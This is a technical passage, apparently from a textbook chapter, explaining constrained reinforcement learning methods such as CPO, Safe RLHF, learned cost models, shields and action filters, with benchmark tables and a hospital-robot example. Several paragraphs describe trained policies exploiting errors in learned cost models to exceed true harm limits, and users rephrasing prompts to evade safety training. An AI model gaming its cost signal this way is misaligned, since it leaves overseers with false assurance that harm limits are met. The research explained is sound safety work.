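Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), shares its name with the whole family of methods. It tries to keep every policy during training within the limit. At each update, it calculates a new multiplier from the current policy's cost instead of carrying one over from the previous update.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what a new policy costs until the agent has run it. CPO estimates the cost from the current policy's data. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return that the agent expects from taking action *a* in state *s* instead of behaving as usual, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. From the current policy π_k, the algorithm looks for a new policy π that solves

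maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The averages use the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take. They don't account for the different states that the new policy will visit. The second condition, called a trust region, keeps the two policies close enough that this matters little. It resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, except that it measures distance from the current policy, so the policy can still change a lot over many updates.

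Solving this exactly would take too long for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations. If Δ is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

maximise g · Δ subject to c + b · Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of reward and cost, c is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if the policy is within the limit), and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows. The solution moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is the newly calculated multiplier. The program then checks the proposed step against the data and shortens it until both conditions hold.

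Suppose the hospital robot starts by imitating porters who take the long route on 90% of trips and the middle and short routes on 5% each. With δ = 0.01, the first update raises the short route's share to about 8%. After roughly six updates, the robot reaches the limit of 0.03 collisions a trip, with about a quarter of its trips on the short route and most of the rest on the long one. Further updates keep the collision rate at the limit by moving trips to the middle route, four from the long route for every one from the short route. The robot ends with the same 12.5% mixture as before without exceeding the limit on the way, provided that its estimates are accurate.

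A robot that starts by choosing routes at random averages 0.04 collisions per trip, and no policy inside the trust region meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces expected collisions as much as the trust region allows. This lowers the rate to about 0.034, and the next update can reach 0.03.

The hospital robot makes one decision a trip, so a new policy can't lead it into unfamiliar states. In longer tasks it can, and Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can then overshoot:

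C(π_k+1) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage, ignoring its sign. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the second term about 5,600ε. For the four-legged robot running in circles, the limit was 10. To guarantee an overshoot of no more than 1, ε would have to be below 0.0002. The robot's cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe area, so its discounted total can never exceed 200, and once ε passes about 0.034 the bound allows more than that. The bound also applies to the exact update, not to the straight-line approximation that the program uses.

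The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, CPO held the cost close to the limit for most of training, while a multiplier method with the same trust region repeatedly overshot or overcorrected. To leave a margin, they applied the limit to the cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe area soon. This almost cancelled the approximation errors, although CPO came close to satisfying the limit without it.

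Later papers still disagree about what CPO guarantees. *CSPO* (2026) describes CPO as enforcing feasibility at each iteration, whereas *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) more accurately describes it as bounding the worst-case violation.

### Results on simulated tasks

Moghimi and Ávila Pires note in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) that simple multiplier methods matched or beat more sophisticated ones on the 2019 Safety Gym tasks. Two newer benchmarks test a wider range of tasks. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses six tasks in the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the screen. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses eight tasks with simulated robots, each at three levels of difficulty, and limits the cost of an episode to 25.

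The table gives the trained agents' reward and then their cost on the easiest level of six tasks. The first four tasks come from CRAX, with ten training runs per result, and the last two come from HASARD, with five.

| Task | Limit | No limit | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | PID multiplier | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 25 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 34.0 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
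| Reach a target with a robot arm | 25 | 205.9 / 84.8 | 82.6 / 19.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 89.4 / 23.4 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
| Run below a speed limit | 25 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Push a block past hazards | 25 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Carry weapons without overloading | About 50 | 9.68 / 109.3 | 5.47 / 3.67 | 7.51 / 52.4 | 8.99 / 49.8 | Not tested |
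| Hit targets but not bystanders | About 5 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 | Not tested |

In CRAX, a fixed penalty of one point per unit of cost was too harsh on some tasks and too mild on others. It made the running agent far more cautious than necessary, but left the block-pushing agent's cost at six times the limit. The multiplier methods ended with costs near or below the limit in every row.

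Across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty in CRAX, the plain multiplier method finished within the limit 96% of the time, the trust-region method 83%, the PID version 79%, the fixed penalty 50% and training without a limit 12%. A cost of 25.1 counts as a failure in these percentages, just as a cost of 250 does. The PID version missed the limit five times but never exceeded 26.5, while the fixed penalty reached 418 on the hardest pushing task.

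The methods rank differently on reward. The plain multiplier method had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two of the 24 cases, compared with six for the trust-region method and eight for P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit. The trust-region method was FOCOPS, a simplified relative of CPO. It did very well at navigation but barely learned to run, which is why its running agent was so safe. CRAX did not include CPO, and HASARD had no trust-region method, so neither benchmark shows whether CPO's added complexity is worthwhile.

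Ordinary training settings can also change how the methods rank. On the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip range, which restricts how far each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The plain multiplier method's reward rose from 25 to 81 while its cost stayed at the limit. FOCOPS scored 50 in the same comparison, although adjusting one of its own settings in a longer run raised this to 71. A difference between two safety methods may therefore reflect how carefully researchers tuned the underlying learner.

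The final figures also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four of the methods on the easiest level. On the running task, all except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, although all four finished within it. On two of the three navigation tasks, every method violated the limit noticeably. On tasks where either the plain multiplier or the PID version violated the limit, the PID version violated it less, a benefit that the final results don't show.

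Agents can also become too cautious, especially on hard tasks where most early attempts incur high costs. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained PID agents to collect health items while avoiding poison. An agent trained only on the hardest level learned to do very little and earned a reward of 6.7. Another agent worked up through the three difficulty levels in the same number of steps and earned 18.8. Both kept their costs below 5.

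### Rare disasters and acceptable averages

A limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish between many small harms and one large harm with the same total. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut past a staircase. It causes no minor collisions there, but once in 5,000 trips it knocks somebody down the stairs, which the hospital counts as 100 collisions. The expected cost is 0.02 a trip, the same as on the middle route, so the limit permits both routes.

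A limit on average harm can also be met when all the harm falls on one group. Suppose the robot visits four wards equally often and never hits anyone on the way to three of them. It can then always take a route to the fourth ward that averages 0.10 collisions a trip, because the overall average is only 0.025. A separate limit of 0.03 for each ward would rule out that route. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by applying a limit in each state, with a neural network that supplies the multipliers. In the paper's experiments, simpler multiplier methods oscillated heavily, while the proposed method settled on safe policies.

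One way to address the staircase problem is to limit the worst outcomes directly. *TRC* (2023) combines a trust region with a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. On the middle route, the worst 1% of trips all involve one collision, so the measure is 1. On the staircase route it is 2, so a limit of 1.5 would permit only the middle route. But if the hospital chose the worst 10% instead, both routes would score 0.2. Measuring a narrow tail also takes a lot of data, since a sample of 1,000 trips past the staircase has about an 82% chance of containing no fall.

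Another response is to give each run a budget and count only the cost above it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires require the average excess to be almost zero, so runs under budget can't offset a run that exceeds it. Their agent also observes how much of its budget remains, so a hospital robot with a budget for each shift could take the long route after an early collision. They tested variants on a simulated car driving to goals, with a budget of 25 and 5,000 test episodes for each variant.

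| What the limit applies to | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost when over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, agent sees the remaining budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost, trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess cost, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The first agent's average cost was well within its limit, but it exceeded the limit in almost a third of episodes, usually by a wide margin. Letting the agent see its remaining budget made no difference by itself. Limiting the excess produced the improvement, but reduced the return by 9% to 18%. In all 16 navigation tasks, the version trained for many budgets still earned more than every rival method while keeping its average cost below 25. The comparison favours this version somewhat, because Moghimi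 and Ávila Pires picked the best of four budgets for each task after training, and their agent used a more sophisticated method to predict costs.

Some hospitals would want no run to exceed its budget, a requirement called an almost-sure constraint. Sauté RL, a method from 2022, aims to meet it by tracking the remaining budget and penalising the agent once the budget runs out. Tomilin and colleagues found that in CRAX it met even the ordinary average limit in only a quarter of cases. On the task of reaching goals among hazards, its cost was 94, compared with 100 for an agent with no limit. Raising the discount on the budget from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the cost to 0.2, but the reward fell below zero. The method's guarantee applies to the ideal solution, so it is of little use if training doesn't find that solution. Where a single violation would be unacceptable, engineers usually add a separate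 mechanism that checks each action before the robot takes it.

### Choosing the cost and the limit

None of these methods protects anything the cost function leaves out, such as the drip stands the hospital's bump sensor missed. In CRAX's block-pushing task, the cost counts only the agent's contact with hazards, and the block can pass through them freely. The benchmarks score agents with the same cost function used in training, so they can't measure the harm such a block might do outside the simulation.

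Setting a separate budget for each kind of harm also helps. The standard tasks often add several kinds of cost into one number, so an agent can trade one harm for another. Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate budgets for three harms in a driving task: entering hazard areas, touching vases and knocking them about. With a single budget, the agent achieved a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. With one suitable set of separate budgets, it achieved a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. Whoever sets separate budgets has more decisions to make, but a hospital would probably rather decide for itself how to weigh bumping a drip stand against bumping a patient.

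Choosing the limit is also a judgement, and engineers can show the hospital what each choice would sacrifice. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained the plain multiplier method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent can work to a new limit without retraining, so its operators can compare the results of many limits.

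For the delivery robot, raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.05 would add 0.5 points of task reward, and lowering it to 0.01 would lose 1.75. The trade-off changes sharply at 0.02. Above that level, each 0.01 increase in the limit adds 0.25 points, because the robot replaces some middle trips with short ones. Below it, each 0.01 decrease loses 1.5 points, because the robot must replace middle trips with long ones. A hospital that saw these figures might well choose 0.02, and the robot would then take the middle route every time.

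## Learning the limits from human feedback

The hospital can enforce its limit of 0.03 collisions a trip because the robot's bump sensor counts them. Suppose the hospital also wants the robot not to frighten patients. A nurse watching a recording can tell when the robot has cut in too close to someone on crutches, but she couldn't write a formula that covers distance, speed, angle and the patient's condition. Constrained training needs a cost for every step, so the engineers have to learn that cost, and often the limit as well, from people.

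### Separate judgements of help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for a language model. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared each pair of responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to decide which of the two mattered more. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete and well-organised answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness.

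The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together train a cost model, which predicts a cost Ĉ for each response, by minimising

L = −Σ log σ(Ĉ(more harmful) − Ĉ(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s · Ĉ(response))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. Comparisons alone would determine only the differences between costs. The labels add a zero point, because the second sum treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero.

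The last step trains the policy with a multiplier. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible response. They therefore limited the average:

E[Ĉ] + d ≤ 0

The margin d matters because these costs, unlike collision counts, can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If every harmful response scored +3 and every safe one −3, a limit of zero with no margin would allow half of all responses to be harmful. A margin of 2.4 would reduce that to one in ten. Engineers can't calculate the right margin without knowing how the cost model's scores will be distributed, so they have to try a value and check how much harm remains.

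Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still provoked harmful responses and added them to the training set. After the third round, the share of harmful responses had fallen to 2.45%. Crowdworkers judged the responses, so this figure doesn't depend on the cost model being right. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

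The researchers also tried replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty on cost. They tested seven penalties between 0.01 and 100, and all of them gave a worse balance according to GPT-4. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less, which suggests that the model learns something about degrees of harm from the comparisons that it doesn't learn from the labels.

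Separate questions also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Alpaca-7B was weak even in 2023 and the tests covered only single exchanges. However, most later work on learned limits starts from the same design.

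### What later versions changed

Safe RLHF provides no probability that the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added one. Their method splits the prompts into two sets and trains on the first under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then generates responses to the second set and releases the model only if

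mean cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m ≤ limit

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the confidence that the engineers want. If the model fails, the method returns "no solution found", and the engineers can keep their old model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, a number the engineers choose in advance.

With δ = 0.1, a delivery robot that averages 0.02 collisions a trip would need about 320 test trips to show that it meets the limit of 0.03, assuming its test results matched its true average. A robot that averages exactly 0.03 would fail the test nine times in ten, however many trips it made, so training has to bring its average below the limit.

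In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, every model passed the test and none broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. If the real failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. In a comparison at five limits, with one run for each, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. On 100 prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the new method more harmless than Safe RLHF on 46 and less harmless on 29.

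The proof assumes that the average cost in the test follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for rare disasters. If rare falls bring the expected cost of a trip past the staircase to 0.02, a test of 1,000 trips would usually include no falls. The measured mean and standard deviation would then both be zero, and the robot would pass even with a limit of 0.01. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a cap on the cost of each response. But if a trip could cost up to 100, this bound would add about 3.4 to the measured average, so no robot could pass.

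The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt after release as before, although some will rephrase their requests to get round the training. The cost model in this work learns only from comparisons, without the terms that Dai and colleagues added for safety labels. Its loss therefore doesn't fix the zero point of the cost scale, so a limit of zero has no definite connection to what people would call harmful.

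*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2026) presents a method that calculates scores from the share of people who make each choice, without learning a reward model or a cost model. If 73% of evaluators call a trip safe, and the logistic formula describes how they decide, the trip's score must be one point on the safe side of the border. The algorithm applies the same calculation to helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to update the policy, and uses the safe-or-harmful labels to update the multiplier.

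This removes the risk that a policy exploits the errors of a learned model, but relies more heavily on people. Evaluators have to supply new judgements at every policy update, and the engineers have to know the formula that links people's choices to reward and cost. If evaluators are more cautious than the formula assumes, every estimate will be wrong. The paper proves that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, its two algorithms converge at a known rate to the best policy within the limit.

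Other researchers have changed the training method or made the trade-off between reward and cost after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training much as DPO did for ordinary RLHF, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates a response.

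### Inferring limits from demonstrations

People also reveal limits by what they avoid. Engineers who already know the task reward can use inverse constrained reinforcement learning to infer the constraints that would explain why an expert gave up some of that reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) traces the approach to Scobee and Sastry (2020), who adapted maximum entropy IRL to the problem.

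Suppose a hospital rule keeps porters out of the waiting area, but the engineers don't know about it. They record 20 trips, 19 by the middle route and one by the long route. Under the exponential choice rule, an unrestricted porter who cared only about task reward would take the short route on 88% of trips, the middle route on 12% and the long route on 0.6%. If the short route is forbidden, the predictions become 95% for the middle route and 5% for the long one. Each recorded trip is about eight times as probable if the short route is forbidden, so the engineers can be confident that something rules it out.

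Ordinary IRL would wrongly represent the rule as a large penalty for collisions, and a robot with that reward might still go through the waiting area if a delivery became urgent enough. A robot that has inferred a prohibition stays out, which is correct if there really is a rule. But the inference depends on knowing the full task reward. If the porters avoid the waiting area only because their trolleys are hard to steer between the seats, the method will infer a rule that doesn't exist.

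It is also hard to infer a numerical limit precisely from demonstrations. If porters always take the middle route, any limit from 0.02 up to just under 0.10 collisions a trip would explain why they don't take the short one, assuming they never mix routes to use up the whole allowance. To narrow the range, the engineers would need to see porters work in other corridors with collision rates between those two figures.

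Li and colleagues object that inverse constrained methods depend on detailed expert demonstrations, which are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. The experts must also do the task well while staying within the limit. Comparisons don't require such experts, but they need recordings of unsafe behaviour, whereas an expert's trips can reveal a prohibition without anyone breaking it.

Comparisons can also take a lot of time. Li and colleagues used 20,000 queries per task in their robot experiments. At four seconds each, that would be 22 hours of judging, and their recordings ran to 1,000 steps, so a person would need much longer. (In the experiments, a program answered the queries.)

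### When comparisons understate harm

A cost model can rank every trip correctly and identify every unsafe one, yet still let a dangerous policy through. Suppose nurses watch 100 trips. Nothing happens on 95 of them, but on each of the other five the robot hits two people. Those five trips have a true cost of 2 each, so the true mean is 0.10. If the cost model scores them at 0.5 each and the rest at zero, the estimated mean is 0.025 and the policy meets the limit of 0.03.

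The Bradley–Terry loss does little to correct this, because unanimous choices show which of two trips people prefer but not by how much. The gap the model learns between the two trips then depends largely on when training stops.

Li and colleagues argue that the error is usually in the dangerous direction, an underestimate of the expected cost. In many safety problems one accident leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs and raise the mean. The cost distributions they obtained from the Bradley–Terry model were closer to symmetric and gave too little weight to those trajectories.

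Their correction, which they call a dead zone, changes how the model learns from safety labels. For a trajectory labelled unsafe, the usual loss is −log σ(Ĉ), which pushes the predicted cost above zero. The new loss is

−log σ(Ĉ − δ)

where δ is a positive number (unrelated to the δ in the safety test above). The model must now push unsafe trajectories above δ to reach the same loss. At a predicted cost of 0.5, the push is 0.38 under the usual loss and 0.62 with δ = 1. In the hospital example, the five scores would need to rise above 0.6 for the model to reject the policy.

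Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, training with the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher predicted cost at each stage than training without it. The proof covers only the safety labels and assumes that training can adjust each trajectory's cost independently, whereas updating a neural network changes many costs at once. A higher predicted cost is also not necessarily more accurate. If the robot had a double collision on only one trip in 100, its true mean cost would be 0.02, but a model that scored that trip at 4 would estimate 0.04 and reject a safe policy.

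The full method also adds a term that favours more spread-out cost predictions, and it updates the cost model with fresh labels during policy training. The table compares this method with a standard Bradley–Terry cost model, adapted from Safe RLHF, and with an agent given the true cost. Each cell gives the average return, then the true cost, over five runs.

| Task | Limit | True cost known | Bradley–Terry model | Full method with dead zone |
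|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,367 / 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 5,247 / 4.9 |
| Reach a goal | 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

The Bradley–Terry agent exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by 12% to 35%. On the goal task, its cost model estimated an average cost of 0.12, just above the learned limit of zero, but the true cost was 27. The new method met every limit, with some loss of return. On Walker2d, the Bradley–Terry agent did better and also stayed within the limit.

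Accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On the button task, the Bradley–Terry model was 82% accurate, compared with 80% for the new model, even though its agent went much further over the limit. Another method, RLSF, made the opposite error, overestimating costs so badly that its agent became too cautious to press the buttons and ended with a negative return.

The dead zone only helps if δ has a suitable value. Li and colleagues compared three values on two tasks and found that 0.1 was too small, 2 made the agent overcautious and 1 worked best. But they judged this partly by the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, and a hospital learning its cost from nurses has no true distribution to compare with.

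The method adjusts δ during policy training so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. This corrects errors in the number of unsafe trajectories, but not understatement. In the example with 100 trips, the faulty model already predicts five unsafe trips and the nurses label five, so δ would not change.

The experiments also took place under unusually favourable conditions. For the robot and driving tasks, a program produced error-free labels from the true costs, and the initial recordings came from an agent that had trained with the true cost. Nurses would make mistakes and would struggle to tell whether a long recording contained more or less than 20 units of harm. Li and colleagues also ran a small test, which they describe as preliminary, using human preference data and a 1-billion-parameter language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash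 as the judge, their method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

### Whether people must judge harm separately

Asking for separate judgements doubles the number of questions, and a company that already has years of overall preferences can't easily split them. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) tried to recover a shared idea of safety from overall preferences. They assume that people want different things from an agent but all object to the same unsafe behaviour. For example, one nurse may care more about speed and another about quiet corridors, but neither will accept a collision.

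They prove that if everyone's objection to harm outweighs any difference in their other preferences, a single reward model with unlimited data will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. The hospital meets this condition for individual trips, because a collision subtracts 60 points and the task rewards for the routes differ by at most 5.

But that reward model also learns the other preferences of the people who made the comparisons. If most of the comparisons come from nurses who like quiet corridors, a robot trained on the model will favour quiet even when its new task is an urgent delivery. Engineers can add a reward for the new task and adjust the weights of the two rewards, but Lin and Brown found that the results were very sensitive to those weights.

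Their own method groups judgements that seem to reflect similar goals and trains a policy, called a skill, for each group. A second policy then learns a new task by choosing among these skills. It optimises only the task reward, and stays safe because every available skill was learned from the judgements of people who object to harm. They tested two versions in six simulated environments, with three runs each. In the table, a reward of 1 equals the reward of an agent that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of an agent that ignores safety.

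| What the agent learns from | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and separate safety judgements | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward and one model of mixed judgements, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills from mixed judgements, two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Mixed judgements therefore contain enough information to prevent nearly all the harm in these tasks. Separate judgements still did better on both measures, and the gap was larger in some environments. On a reaching task, the two versions of the new method had costs of 0.17 and 0.07, compared with 0.02 for separate judgements.

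The results weaken the claim that people must judge harm separately, but support the claim that doing so makes the learning problem easier. A program supplied the judgements in these experiments, so they can't test the other argument for separation, that people find the questions clearer. The agreement rates that Dai and colleagues measured are better evidence for that. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the judgements, safety deteriorated while task performance hardly changed, so confusion among the people judging would mostly reduce safety.

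Lin and Brown also treat safety as a near-absolute prohibition on harm. Their method cannot express a limit such as 0.03 collisions a trip, or change it later without new data. And if some nurses would accept a slight fright to get urgent medicine sooner, the crowd shares no single rule for the method to recover. A hospital with a large archive of mixed comparisons could reasonably start with this approach, but one about to collect new data has good reason to ask about harm separately.

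### What a learned limit can guarantee

A limit on a learned cost restricts the model's predictions. The true cost of a policy is

C(π) = Ĉ(π) + E[c − ĉ]

where c is the true cost of each trajectory, ĉ is the predicted one, and the average covers the trajectories that the policy itself produces. For the 100 trips above, this is 0.10 = 0.025 + 0.075. A test like that of Chittepu and colleagues can establish the first term very precisely, but it uses the cost model to score the test responses, so more testing tells the engineers nothing about the second term. Their 30 successful trials have the same weakness, because the same cost model decided whether each finished policy was safe.

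The guarantee applies to real harm only if engineers can bound the second term, whose size depends on the policy. A cost model may be accurate on the recordings used to train it but much less accurate after training has pushed the policy towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates, as happens with reward models. In experiments by Li and colleagues, cost models that received no fresh labels during policy training led to true costs of 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the box task, both above the limit. With 2,000 fresh queries, the costs fell to 18.5 and 34.9.

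People can also check the finished policy without using the cost model's scores. If nurses inspect 99 randomly chosen trips and find no harm, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of trips are harmful. If a trip could involve as many as two collisions, the hospital would need 199 trips without a collision to show, with the same confidence, that the robot averages no more than 0.03 collisions per trip. Each new version of the policy would need its own inspection, and the result would hold only while the corridors and patients stayed much the same.

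Even then, the guarantee covers only harm that inspectors can recognise. If the nurses watch recordings without sound, they can judge 199 trips clean and still not know that the robot's warning beep wakes patients at night.

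## Avoiding harm during training with models and action filters

A robot that learns only from experience has to encounter a hazard before it can learn to avoid it. Even a heavy penalty doesn't change this, because the agent must break a rule often enough for the penalty to affect its choices, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) explain in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*.

Showing that a route is safe also takes many trips. As in the nurses' inspection of a finished policy, the hospital needs about 100 trips in a row without a collision to be 95% confident that a route meets the limit of 0.03. On the short route, 100 trips would cause about 10 collisions. The middle route is within the limit, but it would pass this test only 13% of the time. To keep the harm small, the hospital could abandon a route after its first collision, but it would then usually abandon the middle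 route too. A test that allowed some collisions and passed the middle route four times in five would need roughly 1,600 trips, with about 32 collisions.

To cause less harm while it learns, the agent needs information that doesn't come from its own accidents, such as a model of the building, a log of earlier trips or a policy that is already safe. Safe exploration methods differ mainly in which of these they use, and their guarantees hold only if the information is right.

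### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a program that checks the agent's actions and blocks the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before training from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example □(¬COLLIDE), which requires that no collision occurs at any step. The model, or abstraction, describes what could happen after each action, but not how likely each outcome is.

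The algorithm treats safety as a game in which the environment may do anything that the abstraction allows. It looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes any state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. During training, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

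A shield can therefore act long before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank with a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The outflow can be zero during that time. The shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 metre a second and takes one second and half a metre to stop. If the abstraction assumes people walk at up to 1.5 metres a second, someone walking towards the robot could cover another 1.5 metres in that time, so the shield has to make the robot brake when the person is 2 metres away.

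A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace the action if it is unsafe. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never violates the specification, however badly it learns, as long as the real environment behaves in ways the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction.

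A child who runs towards the robot at 3 metres a second violates the assumption behind the proof, and reaches the robot while it is still moving at almost half its full speed. The shield may then stop restricting the robot, because the algorithm counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the agent and permits every action afterwards. Engineers would have to add their own rule for this case, such as an immediate stop.

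In the experiments, shields for two gridworlds, a simulated car and the water tank took about two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without affecting performance. But the gridworld abstractions were exact, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator, whereas a hospital robot would have to estimate people's positions from its sensors.

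### Correcting an action as little as possible

Dalal and colleagues designed a filter for continuous actions, such as speeds and forces, that learns the effects of actions from data. It needs a log of single steps and a measured safety signal *c*, such as a distance or a temperature, that must stay at or below a cap *C*. A neural network learns from the log how strongly each action changes the signal:

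c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

Here g(s) is the signal's sensitivity to the action in state *s*. When the agent proposes an action *a*, the filter finds the nearest action that keeps the predicted signal within the cap. If only one cap matters at a time, the answer is

a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))

For a robot approaching a trolley, the signal could be minus the distance in metres, with a cap of −0.5 to keep the robot at least half a metre away. If the robot is 0.9 metres away and its proposed speed for the next half second is 1 metre a second, then g is 0.5 and the predicted signal is −0.4. That is 0.1 over the cap, so λ is 0.4 and the filter reduces the speed to 0.8 metres a second, which leaves the robot exactly half a metre from the trolley.

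The method assumes that the signal responds smoothly to actions and that the agent can prevent a violation within one or a few steps. A heavy robot that controls its acceleration instead of its speed may not be able to react that quickly. The filter checks only the next half second, so it can let the robot use up its whole margin at full speed, when the robot still needs another half metre to stop. Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by having the filter act some distance before the real boundary. The hospital's engineers would have to make that distance at least as long as the robot's braking distance. A shield would account for braking distance automatically if its abstraction included it. The formula also corrects for only one cap at a time, so in a narrow gap between a wall and a trolley, steering away from one could take the robot into the other.

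On four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target inside a bounded area, agents with the filter never crossed the boundary in ten runs per task. When the researchers instead penalised agents for getting close to the boundary, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at all six distances they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only agents with the filter learned successfully, because the others kept hitting the walls before they reached the target.

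However, these counts begin after the filter has learned its model. For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode early if the agent crossed the boundary. They compare this early ending to industrial systems in which a cautious backup controller takes over when a reading becomes dangerous. A hospital with good logs could skip the random episodes, but without them it would risk the collisions the filter is meant to prevent.

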